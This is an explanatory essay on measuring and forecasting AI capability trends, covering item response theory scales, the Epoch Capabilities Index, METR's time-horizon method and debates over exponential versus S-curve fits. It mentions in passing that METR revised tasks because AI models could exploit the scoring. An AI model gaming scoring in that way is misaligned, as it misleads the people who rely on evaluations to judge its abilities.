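The roughly straight trend is the most useful result in the Rosetta Stone paper, but it depends on the units used for ability. If we replace each ability C with e^C and adjust the benchmark curves to match, every predicted score stays the same and the AI models keep their order. But the frontier then grows exponentially, by 73% a year, instead of linearly, by 0.55 units a year. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether C or e^C is the true measure of ability.

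The choice of C as the scale rests on the assumption that every benchmark has the same logistic curve, apart from a shift (its difficulty) and a stretch (its slope). The curves would no longer be logistic on the e^C scale. Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other quantities need not be linear in ECI points. For example, when the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so the same AI models show steady progress on the ECI and exponential growth in time horizon.

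On the paper's scale, GPT-4 is about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 is about 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second step feel smaller, or that the estimates for older AI models are unreliable.

The assumption of a common curve can be tested by plotting the logits of scores on one benchmark against those on another. If the assumption holds, the points should form a straight line. Costa's comparison of MMLU and MMLU-Pro was consistent with this, though it used only six AI models. But a benchmark with an easy half and a hard half, like the one in the previous section, would violate the assumption, and an index based on that benchmark alone would falsely show a slowdown and a surge.

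Combining dozens of benchmarks should average out many such distortions, but only if they differ from one benchmark to the next. Several newer benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, use all-or-nothing scoring, which tends to produce a Gompertz curve. A shift towards such benchmarks could bend the trend in ability even if AI models improved at a constant pace.

Errors in the ability scale largely cancel when someone forecasts a benchmark score a year ahead, because they use the same curves to estimate ability and to convert it back into a score. The errors matter more for a forecast of ability itself, such as 4.4 in October 2028. That value is far above the ability of any AI model in the data, and another scale that fitted past scores equally well could give a different value for the frontier at that date.

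### Forecasting from single questions and training compute

Some of these problems disappear when results are available for every question. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, relate ability to training compute instead of release date, in two steps:

θ = k·log(compute) + m

score = the average of σ(a(θ − b)) over all the questions

Each question has its own slope a and difficulty b, while k and m are fitted to each series of AI models. The benchmark's curve therefore comes from its actual mix of easy and hard questions and doesn't have to be logistic.

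Truong and colleagues used 37,682 multiple-choice questions from ten benchmarks and 6,612 saved versions of small AI models, with 4 million to 1 billion parameters. The AI models came from 25 series, each trained on a different mixture of text. For each question, they recorded the probability that the AI model gave to the correct option, which carries more information than marking the answer right or wrong. They estimated the questions' slopes and difficulties from five of the series. For the other 20, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to estimate ability.

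The test was to predict, from smaller AI models, which text mixtures would give the highest accuracy at 1 billion parameters. On three benchmarks, including MMLU, the IRT method matched the best conventional method, which predicts a benchmark's score from the AI model's loss. It did better on four others and found no useful trend on the remaining three, BoolQ, HellaSwag and WinoGrande. Truong and colleagues attribute the lack of a trend to questions too similar in difficulty to separate strong AI models from weak ones. The standard deviation of question difficulty was 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions.

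In a second experiment, more relevant to forecasts for hard benchmarks, Truong and colleagues estimated ability from the easier half of a benchmark's questions and used it to predict scores on the harder half. The errors were generally small. Abilities estimated from ARC Easy also predicted scores on ARC Challenge, and the ability estimates from the two benchmarks correlated at 0.99. The correlation between the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a mathematics competition, was 0.80, based on only 12 AI models.

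Unlike forecasts of the frontier, these predictions could rely on known difficulties for the hard questions, because the five series used to estimate the difficulties included AI models with 1 billion parameters, the same size as the target. Truong and colleagues accept that the method is limited to established benchmarks, because it needs earlier answers to the same questions, and that difficulties may change with the test set-up. If no AI model has yet solved a benchmark's hardest tasks, IRT can give only a lower bound on their difficulty.

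## Does measuring task length remove the ceiling?

The ability scales of item response theory have no upper limit, but few people outside the field know what a gain of 0.55 units means. METR uses a more familiar measure, the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. Hours have no maximum either, so a trend in hours can keep rising after percentage scores have flattened. But the estimates still depend on having tasks that AI models fail, and by May 2026 METR was running out of them.

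### From human working time to a trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If METR has no usable times, an expert estimates the length.
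2. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. For each AI model, METR fits a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of task length. The lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80% are the model's 50% and 80% time horizons.
4. METR plots the horizons of the frontier models against their release dates and fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon. A straight line on that scale means exponential growth.

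The curve in the third step is:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the formula is simply (h/t)^β. An AI model with a horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 has odds of 4 on a one-hour task, which is a success rate of 80%. Its 80% horizon is therefore one hour. The general formula is:

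80% horizon = h·(1/4)^(1/β)

The next table shows how much the slope matters for three AI models that all have a 50% horizon of four hours.

| Slope β | Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 94% | 6% | 2 hours |

METR's model is close to the Rasch model, with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. METR sets the difficulty from people's working times, whereas the Epoch Capabilities Index estimates it from AI models' scores. METR can therefore add a new task to its scale without first testing old AI models on it, but it must also assume that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI in a regular way.

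A horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI model works on them. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete.

### The ceiling moves to the longest tasks

If an AI model passed every attempt at every task, METR could not give it a horizon. Raising h would always improve the fit, so the best estimate would be infinite, just as a score of 100% has an infinite logit.

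The estimates become unstable well before that. With five tasks of 20 hours each, a slope of 1 and no evidence from shorter tasks, an AI model that solves two of the five has an estimated horizon of 13 hours. Solving three gives 30 hours, four gives 80 hours, and all five gives infinity. In practice, including shorter tasks makes the estimate more stable, but only through the assumed shape of the curve.

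METR reached this range in May 2026. It estimated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, and METR had none longer than 30 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks.

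The wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned earlier, from 5.3 to 66 hours, already showed this problem. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, did not take METR's central estimate of about 12 hours literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and many of their lengths were guesses. Suppose that horizons double every 131 days, one of METR's estimates, and that the target is 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. Models would reach the target 16 months after Opus 4.6 if its horizon was 12 hours, 21 months after if it was 5.3 hours, and six months after if it was 66 hours. A trend line through many AI models is less sensitive to an error in any one of them, but the most recent models have the widest intervals and are also the best evidence of whether the trend is changing.

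Having too few tasks of some lengths can also distort horizons below the top of the range. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because failing every task between two and four hours pulled the whole curve down. That range had only six samples, most of them from cybersecurity contests. The objection describes the fit fairly, but METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little, from 56 to 60 minutes, when METR later added tasks.

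Measuring very high reliability also runs into a ceiling. METR's Thomas Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, more than METR has in total. It would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% were unsolvable, even a perfect AI model would level off at 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero.

### How a larger suite changed the trend

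In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because the instructions were confusing or an AI model could exploit the scoring. According to METR, the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

The longer tasks made the estimates for strong AI models more precise. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate under the old suite to 2.3 times under the new one. However, the horizons also changed, with GPT-5's rising by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and those of two versions of GPT-4 falling by 35% and 57%.

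Raising the recent estimates and lowering the old ones makes the trend steeper. The table shows METR's doubling times under each suite and how long five doublings would take. Five doublings would turn Opus 4.5's 320 minutes into 171 hours, or about a month of work.

| AI models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Five doublings, old suite | Five doublings, new suite |
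|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 32 months | 32 months |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 27 months | 21 months |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 18 months | 15 months |

The first row can't show any change before 2023, because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. In the second row, changing the task suite makes the forecast almost six months earlier, although part of that may come from the smaller set of AI models that METR retested. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of choosing tasks without a rigid rule.

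METR also moved its tests to different software, which had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes with the new software, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. On the new tasks, METR ran three AI models on both systems, and each model's horizon was nearly the same on both.

### What the choice of curve does

METR calculated those doubling times before it found a mistake in its statistical software. Until 3 March 2026, the fit included a penalty on steep slopes (regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%, according to Alexander Barry's March 2026 note for METR.

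A flatter curve can lengthen an AI model's 50% horizon and shorten its 80% horizon. Suppose a model solves two-thirds of four-hour tasks, so its odds of success are 2 to 1. With a slope of 1, its 50% horizon is eight hours and its 80% horizon is two hours. With a slope of 0.5 through the same point, the 50% horizon doubles to 16 hours and the 80% horizon halves to one hour.

The penalty raised the 50% horizon most for the strongest AI models. These models still solve many of the longest tasks, so their curves extend past most of the data before reaching 50%. For weak models, the penalty tended to lower the horizon. The mistake therefore made progress look slightly faster than it was.

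The same mechanism explains the odd result in the earlier section on task difficulty, where changing Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to passes cut its 50% horizon from 12 hours to nine. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there strongly affect the fit. With a horizon of nine hours and a slope of 1, the predicted success rate on a one-minute task is 99.8%. With a horizon of 12 hours and a slope of 0.6, which is close to what METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply, it is 98.1%. On one-minute tasks, a single failure favours the flatter curve as strongly as about 130 successes favour the steeper one. When the failures are changed to passes, a steeper curve fits best, and it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

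Barry tried several ways to reduce this sensitivity. One multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on even trivial tasks. Others used S-curves with thicker tails, or replaced the likelihood with least squares, which penalises confident mistakes less. Another used a Weibull curve, which assumes that failure can happen at any point during a task. Some methods assumed no formula and averaged or smoothed the results of tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable methods, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. Most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon than METR's curve did. Results for other AI models generally varied less.

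To compare the methods, Barry repeatedly left out one family of similar tasks, refitted each curve and predicted the missing results. A logistic curve with a single slope shared by all AI models predicted best on both measures of error. The data on any one AI model are apparently too noisy to justify a separate slope. Sharing a slope helps most for frontier AI models, because the suite has few tasks beyond their horizons and the shared slope comes largely from AI models that both pass and fail many tasks. However, it assumes that success falls with task length at the same rate for strong and weak AI models.

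The shared slope also makes the 80% horizon the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every AI model, so the two trends have exactly the same doubling time. A forecaster therefore cannot use the 80% trend as independent support for the 50% trend.

Several other methods, including the original logistic curve and the Weibull curve, did similarly well to one another in this test. Reasonable methods also generally gave horizons within METR's wide intervals. Barry considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

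A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, and leaving those tasks out cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. For most other AI models the change is 5–10%. Almost all of the difference comes from the suite's five RE-Bench tasks, which test machine-learning research. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them that Opus 4.5 had never completed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may be unusually good at machine-learning research.

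### How long do the tasks really take people?

The task lengths on the horizontal axis of each curve are also uncertain. Barry estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. METR's intervals do not include this error.

The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are likely to include many whose lengths are too high, just as the top scorers in an exam are likely to have had some luck. An AI model that solves these tasks then gets too long a 50% horizon, so random errors don't simply cancel out. To estimate this effect, Barry added more random error to the lengths, measured how much the horizons changed and extrapolated back to zero error. The table shows the results for Opus 4.6.

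| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon, corrected | 80% horizon, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, own slope | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 7.6 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Logistic, own slope, at most 99.5% success | 11.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 7.1 hours | 1.4 hours |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 6.8 hours | 1.2 hours |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 7.9 hours | 1.5 hours |

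The correction brings the four 50% horizons much closer together, and the shared-slope curve needed the least correction, which is another point in its favour. But the correction is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much error as the data already contain, the effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%. A cruder check, which capped every task length at eight hours, lowered recent 50% horizons by only 10–15%.

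Other errors raise or lower all the horizons together. METR ignores failed human attempts, but a professional giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting these failures would raise horizons by 28–47%. METR has been reluctant to use them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. In the other direction, METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, since its testers start without any background.

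Doubling times are much less sensitive to these errors. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the trend line would move up without changing slope. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in all of ErnestScribbler's variations.

An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. Suppose METR's lengths are right for one-minute tasks but double the true length for tasks measured at ten hours, with the error growing smoothly in between. Measured growth from one minute to ten hours is 9.2 doublings, but true growth would be 8.2, so the true doubling time would be about 12% longer. ErnestScribbler could not test one possible cause of such an error, that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people.

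Kwa argues that such an error would matter little for the long-run trend, because the longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. It could matter more over a short recent period. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has noted that most of the longer tasks have only estimated lengths, so a consistent error in the estimates could lead METR to misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

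### Does ten times as long mean equally much harder?

Even with perfect human times, METR's curve assumes that each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 AI models, up to Claude Mythos Preview. Their starting point was the logistic curve with a shared slope:

logit(p) = α − β·log₂(t)

Each AI model has its own ability α, and all of them share β. The first alternative replaces the logarithm with a flexible curve f, called a spline:

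logit(p) = α − β·f(log₂(t))

The spline f can be steep at some lengths and flat at others, but it can never fall, so longer tasks are never easier on average. All 26 AI models share f, so their combined results determine its shape, and it describes how human time converts into difficulty for AI. Barry also tried splines, but with a separate one for each AI model, and they did not improve the predictions.

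The second alternative is a full IRT model, in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, as in Moss's analysis. A task's difficulty is f at its length plus two random amounts, one shared by all tasks in its family and one specific to the task. Because repeated attempts at a task so often have the same result, the model also gives eight attempts at one task much less weight than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

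Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group's results from the other four. They judged the predictions with 12 measures, combining four scores with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the scores are calculated from the predicted chance of success on every task. One is based on the log-likelihood, and the other, the Brier score, is the squared difference between that chance and the result.

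The other two scores directly measure the accuracy of the 50% and 80% horizons. For an 80% horizon, each failure on a task shorter than the horizon adds a penalty of 0.8 points, and each success on a longer task adds 0.2. A horizon that is too long covers too many of the AI model's failures, and one that is too short leaves too many successes beyond it. The three weightings treat every task equally, treat every task family equally, or fall between the two.

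Both alternatives had better average scores than the shared-slope curve on all 12 measures, and the shared-slope curve beat METR's original method on 11 of them. The evidence comes from pooling many AI models, because the results for most individual models are too uncertain to show a difference.

Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes because, as noted earlier, longer tasks are barely harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Elsewhere, difficulty rises roughly with the logarithm of human time. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's plot. For some AI models in this range, the new horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

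If AI models improved at a steady pace, their time horizon would rise suddenly as they crossed the flat region. If difficulty rose a quarter as fast there, a model would go from 3 to 30 minutes in a quarter of the time it needed to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Someone who extended the trend from inside the flat region would expect the later horizons much too soon.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α from their IRT model, stretched and shifted to match METR's scale as closely as possible. The result is almost identical to METR's plot, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match). The time horizons they estimated match METR's less closely. METR's plot may therefore reflect AI models' general ability on these tasks better than it reflects the length of task they can complete. This supports METR's finding of steady progress but makes its values in minutes and hours less certain.

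The match is partly luck. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it would have failed if f had been further from a straight line. The flat region has little effect on the abilities because it is short and each AI model's ability depends on its results on every task.

Nobody has the data to say how human time converts into difficulty for tasks longer than about 30 hours. A forecast that ability will reach a certain level by 2028 assumes only that the trend continues. A forecast that AI models will then complete month-long tasks also assumes that the conversion stays roughly straight well beyond the longest task in the suite, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume it will. The forecast will be too late if difficulty flattens out again and too early if it rises more steeply.

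Human time also predicts AI success less well in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite an earlier METR study in which human time and AI success were only weakly related for tasks about understanding videos. According to METR, time horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks, partly because AI models perceived images poorly. A time horizon therefore applies only to the kind of task it was measured on, and forecasts in other areas, such as cyber offence, need horizons measured on tasks from those areas.

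### Longer tasks, and tasks without a clear answer

The obvious remedy for a saturated suite is to add longer tasks, but these are expensive to make and time. Their length also has to come from difficulty. METR would not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could solve them in parallel. It wants tasks such as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem.

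Very long time horizons are also hard to define. When Kwa reviewed the method in January 2026, all of METR's tasks were self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI model can replace someone who gets regular advice from a manager, or someone who works entirely alone. Kwa concluded that METR's tasks could not be used to determine which, because none of them included repeated exchanges with a person.

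METR added no entries to its log of measurements between 8 May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview, and early September. By then the log was missing several prominent AI models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR published its next results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

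The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, five doublings take 18 months, compared with 21 months at the earlier estimate of 131 days per doubling. Some of the difference may come from the change of tasks, since the previous change of suite altered the doubling time by even more.

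The update also includes open-ended tasks that rely on judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

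These results limit what a forecaster can conclude from a trend in time horizons. A program can check the answers to most of METR's earlier tasks, and developers can use the same kind of checking to train AI models by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Progress may therefore be faster on such tasks than on work of the same length that needs a human judge. METR had already found that AI models did substantially worse when it assessed their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

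Open-ended tasks can also leave forecasters with no trend to extend, because the success rate is 0% if people judge none of the AI models' designs useful. A smoother measure is harder to build for these tasks than for arithmetic, because grading each design would take an expert's time, and experts may disagree about what counts as useful.

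## Can past data show whether progress will continue, speed up or level off?

A benchmark score must level off because it cannot pass 100%, but the ability behind it can keep rising. Between February and June 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose by only 4.6 points, after rising 39.5 points in the previous three months. Over the same four months, the frontier score on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about six points, slightly faster than the average since late 2024.

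Growth in AI ability will also slow eventually, for example because of the cost of computing power. People disagree about when that will happen and whether the results so far show any sign of it.

### An S-curve with its bend in the past

METR's trend line assumes that time horizons keep doubling at a steady pace. METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small changes in early data can move such a curve's upper limit enormously. In February 2026, Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania challenged this view in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They took METR's 50% horizons for 15 frontier AI models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted this curve:

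h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

h is the horizon, d is the release date and γ is the upper limit. The curve gets steeper until the inflection point, where it reaches half its limit, and then flattens. The fitted inflection point is 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's date.

That implies a low limit. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 138 minutes for GPT-5, released in August. If the curve was between those values in June, its limit is twice its June value, or roughly three to five hours.

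Ge and colleagues also suggest why growth might have looked exponential until now. They treat an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the reasoning training that OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024:

h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d))

The base-model term, b, and the reasoning term, r, are both S-curves, and r applies only to reasoning models. Base models level off first, but reasoning is then improving quickly and keeps the total rising. In the fit, the inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The inflection point for reasoning is a year later than that of the single S-curve, although both come from the same results.

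The paper includes a proof for a simpler case, in which several equally steep S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. Their product grows exponentially at first, then slows in steps, and stops growing after the last inflection point. With two curves, the growth rate roughly halves when the first levels off and falls to zero when the second does. On this view, METR's trend can continue only if new breakthroughs keep arriving to replace the old ones.

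Ge and colleagues do not offer this as a rigorous forecast. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile forecasts of it are.

### Errors in minutes and errors in logarithms

The S-curve appears to fit METR's horizons far better than an exponential. The table gives each curve's mean squared error, in squared minutes, and the quantity each curve was fitted to.

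| Curve | Fitted to | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Horizons in minutes | 27 |
| Product of two S-curves | Results on individual tasks | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Logarithms of horizons | 340 |
| Product of two flexible curves (splines) | Results on individual tasks | 512 |
| Product of two exponentials | Results on individual tasks | 2,875 |

The typical error is therefore about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But of the five curves, only the S-curve was fitted to minimise the error in the last column, and it has three adjustable numbers while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison "is not fair" and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

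The product of two exponentials in the last row has more than eight times the error of METR's curve. It should fit at least as well, because it includes a single exponential as a special case when γ₂ is close to zero. The difference must come from what was minimised in each fit, so the table cannot be used to determine which shape is right.

Squared errors in minutes depend almost entirely on the most recent AI models. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so a curve that predicted zero for it would add only about 1 to the mean squared error. Suppose one curve predicts eight minutes for GPT-4, and another predicts 180 minutes for an AI model with a horizon of 160. The errors are about 4 and 20 minutes, so the second squared error is 25 times as large as the first. On a logarithmic scale, the first prediction is off by one doubling and the second by only 0.17 of a doubling, so the first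 squared error is about 35 times as large as the second.

A slowdown can therefore look important in minutes and trivial in logarithms. If horizons double every six months from a start of 10 minutes, the fifth AI model should reach 160 minutes. If it reaches only 130, the exponential is 30 minutes too high, which is three times the first model's horizon. In logarithms, the error is 0.3 of a doubling, well within the factor of two that Barry attributes to the choice of tasks.

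Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty in a horizon grows roughly in proportion to its length. An estimate of four minutes might be wrong by a few minutes, while METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Logarithms also give a lot of weight to the oldest AI models, whose very short horizons may have little bearing on current progress, but a forecaster can address this by starting the trend later. A fair comparison would fit the S-curve and the exponential to the same AI models in the same units, then test both curves on AI models that neither fit had used.

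### The AI models that came next

Later releases provided such a test. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days after the last AI model in Ge and colleagues' data, and METR added Opus 4.5 to its results in December 2025. Using its larger task suite, METR estimated the model's horizon at 5 hours 20 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours, and in May METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

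METR's change of task suite complicates the comparison, because GPT-5's horizon is 55% longer on the new tasks. Raising the S-curve's limit by the same proportion gives roughly five to seven hours. Opus 4.5 is consistent with that limit. The central estimate for Opus 4.6 is well above it, though the lower end of its interval is not. For Mythos Preview, even the lower end, 8.5 hours, is above the adjusted limit, so the curve's early limit was too low.

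A steady exponential would also have been too low. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new suite, doubling every 196 days gives 6.8 hours by the release of Opus 4.6, and doubling every 131 days gives 9.3 hours.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander used the failed S-curve as a cautionary example ("sigmoid" is another word for an S-curve). He accepts that every exponential must flatten eventually, but argues that it need not do so at the moment someone analyses it. UN demographers repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off in certain countries, but the rates kept falling at the same pace. Energy forecasters made a similar mistake about the growth of solar power. Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they show that people can expect a plateau too early, but not how often they do.

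Ge and colleagues' paper also appeared as a position paper at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, under the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still says that the inflection point has passed, and now also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts. The later AI models are strong evidence against the June 2025 inflection date and the low limit that came with it, but not against an S-curve with a much higher limit, which would look exponential so far.

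### Trends that agree about the past

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss reanalyzed METR's results using the same item response theory model for every trend, changing only the assumption about how ability grows over time. This avoids the problem of unequal fitting methods. Difficulty in this model rises with the logarithm of task length, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic trend makes the horizon double faster and faster. A power law can speed up or slow down, and a saturating trend is an S-curve in ability itself.

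All four fitted the data up to GPT-5.2 about equally well. The table shows when each reaches two 50% horizons. The longer one, 125 years of human work, comes from the AI Futures group's forecasts of when AI could automate coding.

| Trend in ability | One month: average date (95% interval) | 125 years: average date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
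| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The first three trends give dates at most ten months apart for the one-month horizon and at most 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. Each interval is calculated as if its own trend were the right one. A forecaster unsure which trend is right should have a much wider range, including a real chance that AI models reach neither horizon. Moss adds that even the separate intervals are too narrow, because the calculation treats the human task times as exact.

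A simplified example shows how similar past trends can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose we have 18 months of data in which horizons doubled every 4.3 months on average and ended at five hours. The pace could have stayed steady, risen by half between the start and the end, or fallen by a third. If all three versions start and end at the same horizons, the two with a changing pace always stay within 16% of the steady one. The next table extends each version, with its pace continuing to change at the same rate.

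| Pace during the 18 months | Further time to one month (167 hours) | Further time to 125 years (250,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 22 months | 67 months |
| Rising by half | 16 months | 41 months |
| Falling by a third | Never (growth stops at 51 hours) | Never |

METR's estimates are far too imprecise to detect a 16% difference. Estimates for more AI models would help, but equally precise estimates over a longer period would help more, because the gap between a straight line and a curve grows with the square of time.

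Older results only partly fill that need. A METR researcher said that METR's data go back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the four trends to all the available results, and they still fitted about equally well. The results from earlier AI models added a visible kink that no single smooth trend followed closely.

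Moss also tried a hyperbolic trend, in which ability becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date. Even clear evidence of hyperbolic growth would not rule out a plateau. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that hyperbolic growth can match a process closely until the process approaches an upper bound.

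### The change of pace in 2024

The kink in METR's data is one sign that the pace of progress changed in 2024. In an early estimate, Epoch AI put the ECI's growth at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterwards. Its latest estimate uses data from 1 September 2026 and divides AI models by type instead of by date. In that estimate, the frontier of reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for earlier models without reasoning.

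The two lines also start from different levels. On the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the other was at 132.6. The 4.7-point jump equals about nine months of progress at the old pace. It may also explain why the earlier estimate put the change in April, five months before any reasoning model came out, because a bent line with no jump has to steepen early to reach the new level.

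Any line with a break fits past data at least as well as one without, so a better fit alone is poor evidence for a break. Forecasters have two common ways of guarding against this. One is to charge a penalty for every extra adjustable number. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a standard choice:

BIC = n·log(mean squared error) + k·log(n)

Here n is the number of AI models, k is the number of adjustable numbers, and a lower result is better. With 18 AI models, a break that adds two adjustable numbers is worth including only if it reduces the mean squared error by at least 27%.

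The other way is to test each curve on data that wasn't used to fit it. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI fitted eight curves to data from the earliest AI models and measured how well they predicted later ones. It then added one more model to the fit and repeated the process. The main measure was the prediction error over the next six months. The eight curves included a single straight line, a line with a break that was included only if it improved the BIC, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several smooth accelerating curves.

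Separate lines for reasoning models and other models did best on three of the four measures of ability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. On these measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. The result also held when Epoch AI changed how it selected AI models, for example by using only the main numbered releases of three developers. But some of the smooth accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so the test gives strong evidence of a speed-up but doesn't establish its size or shape. Epoch AI also chose the candidate curves in 2026, when it already knew that reasoning models had been important, whereas a forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to draw two lines.

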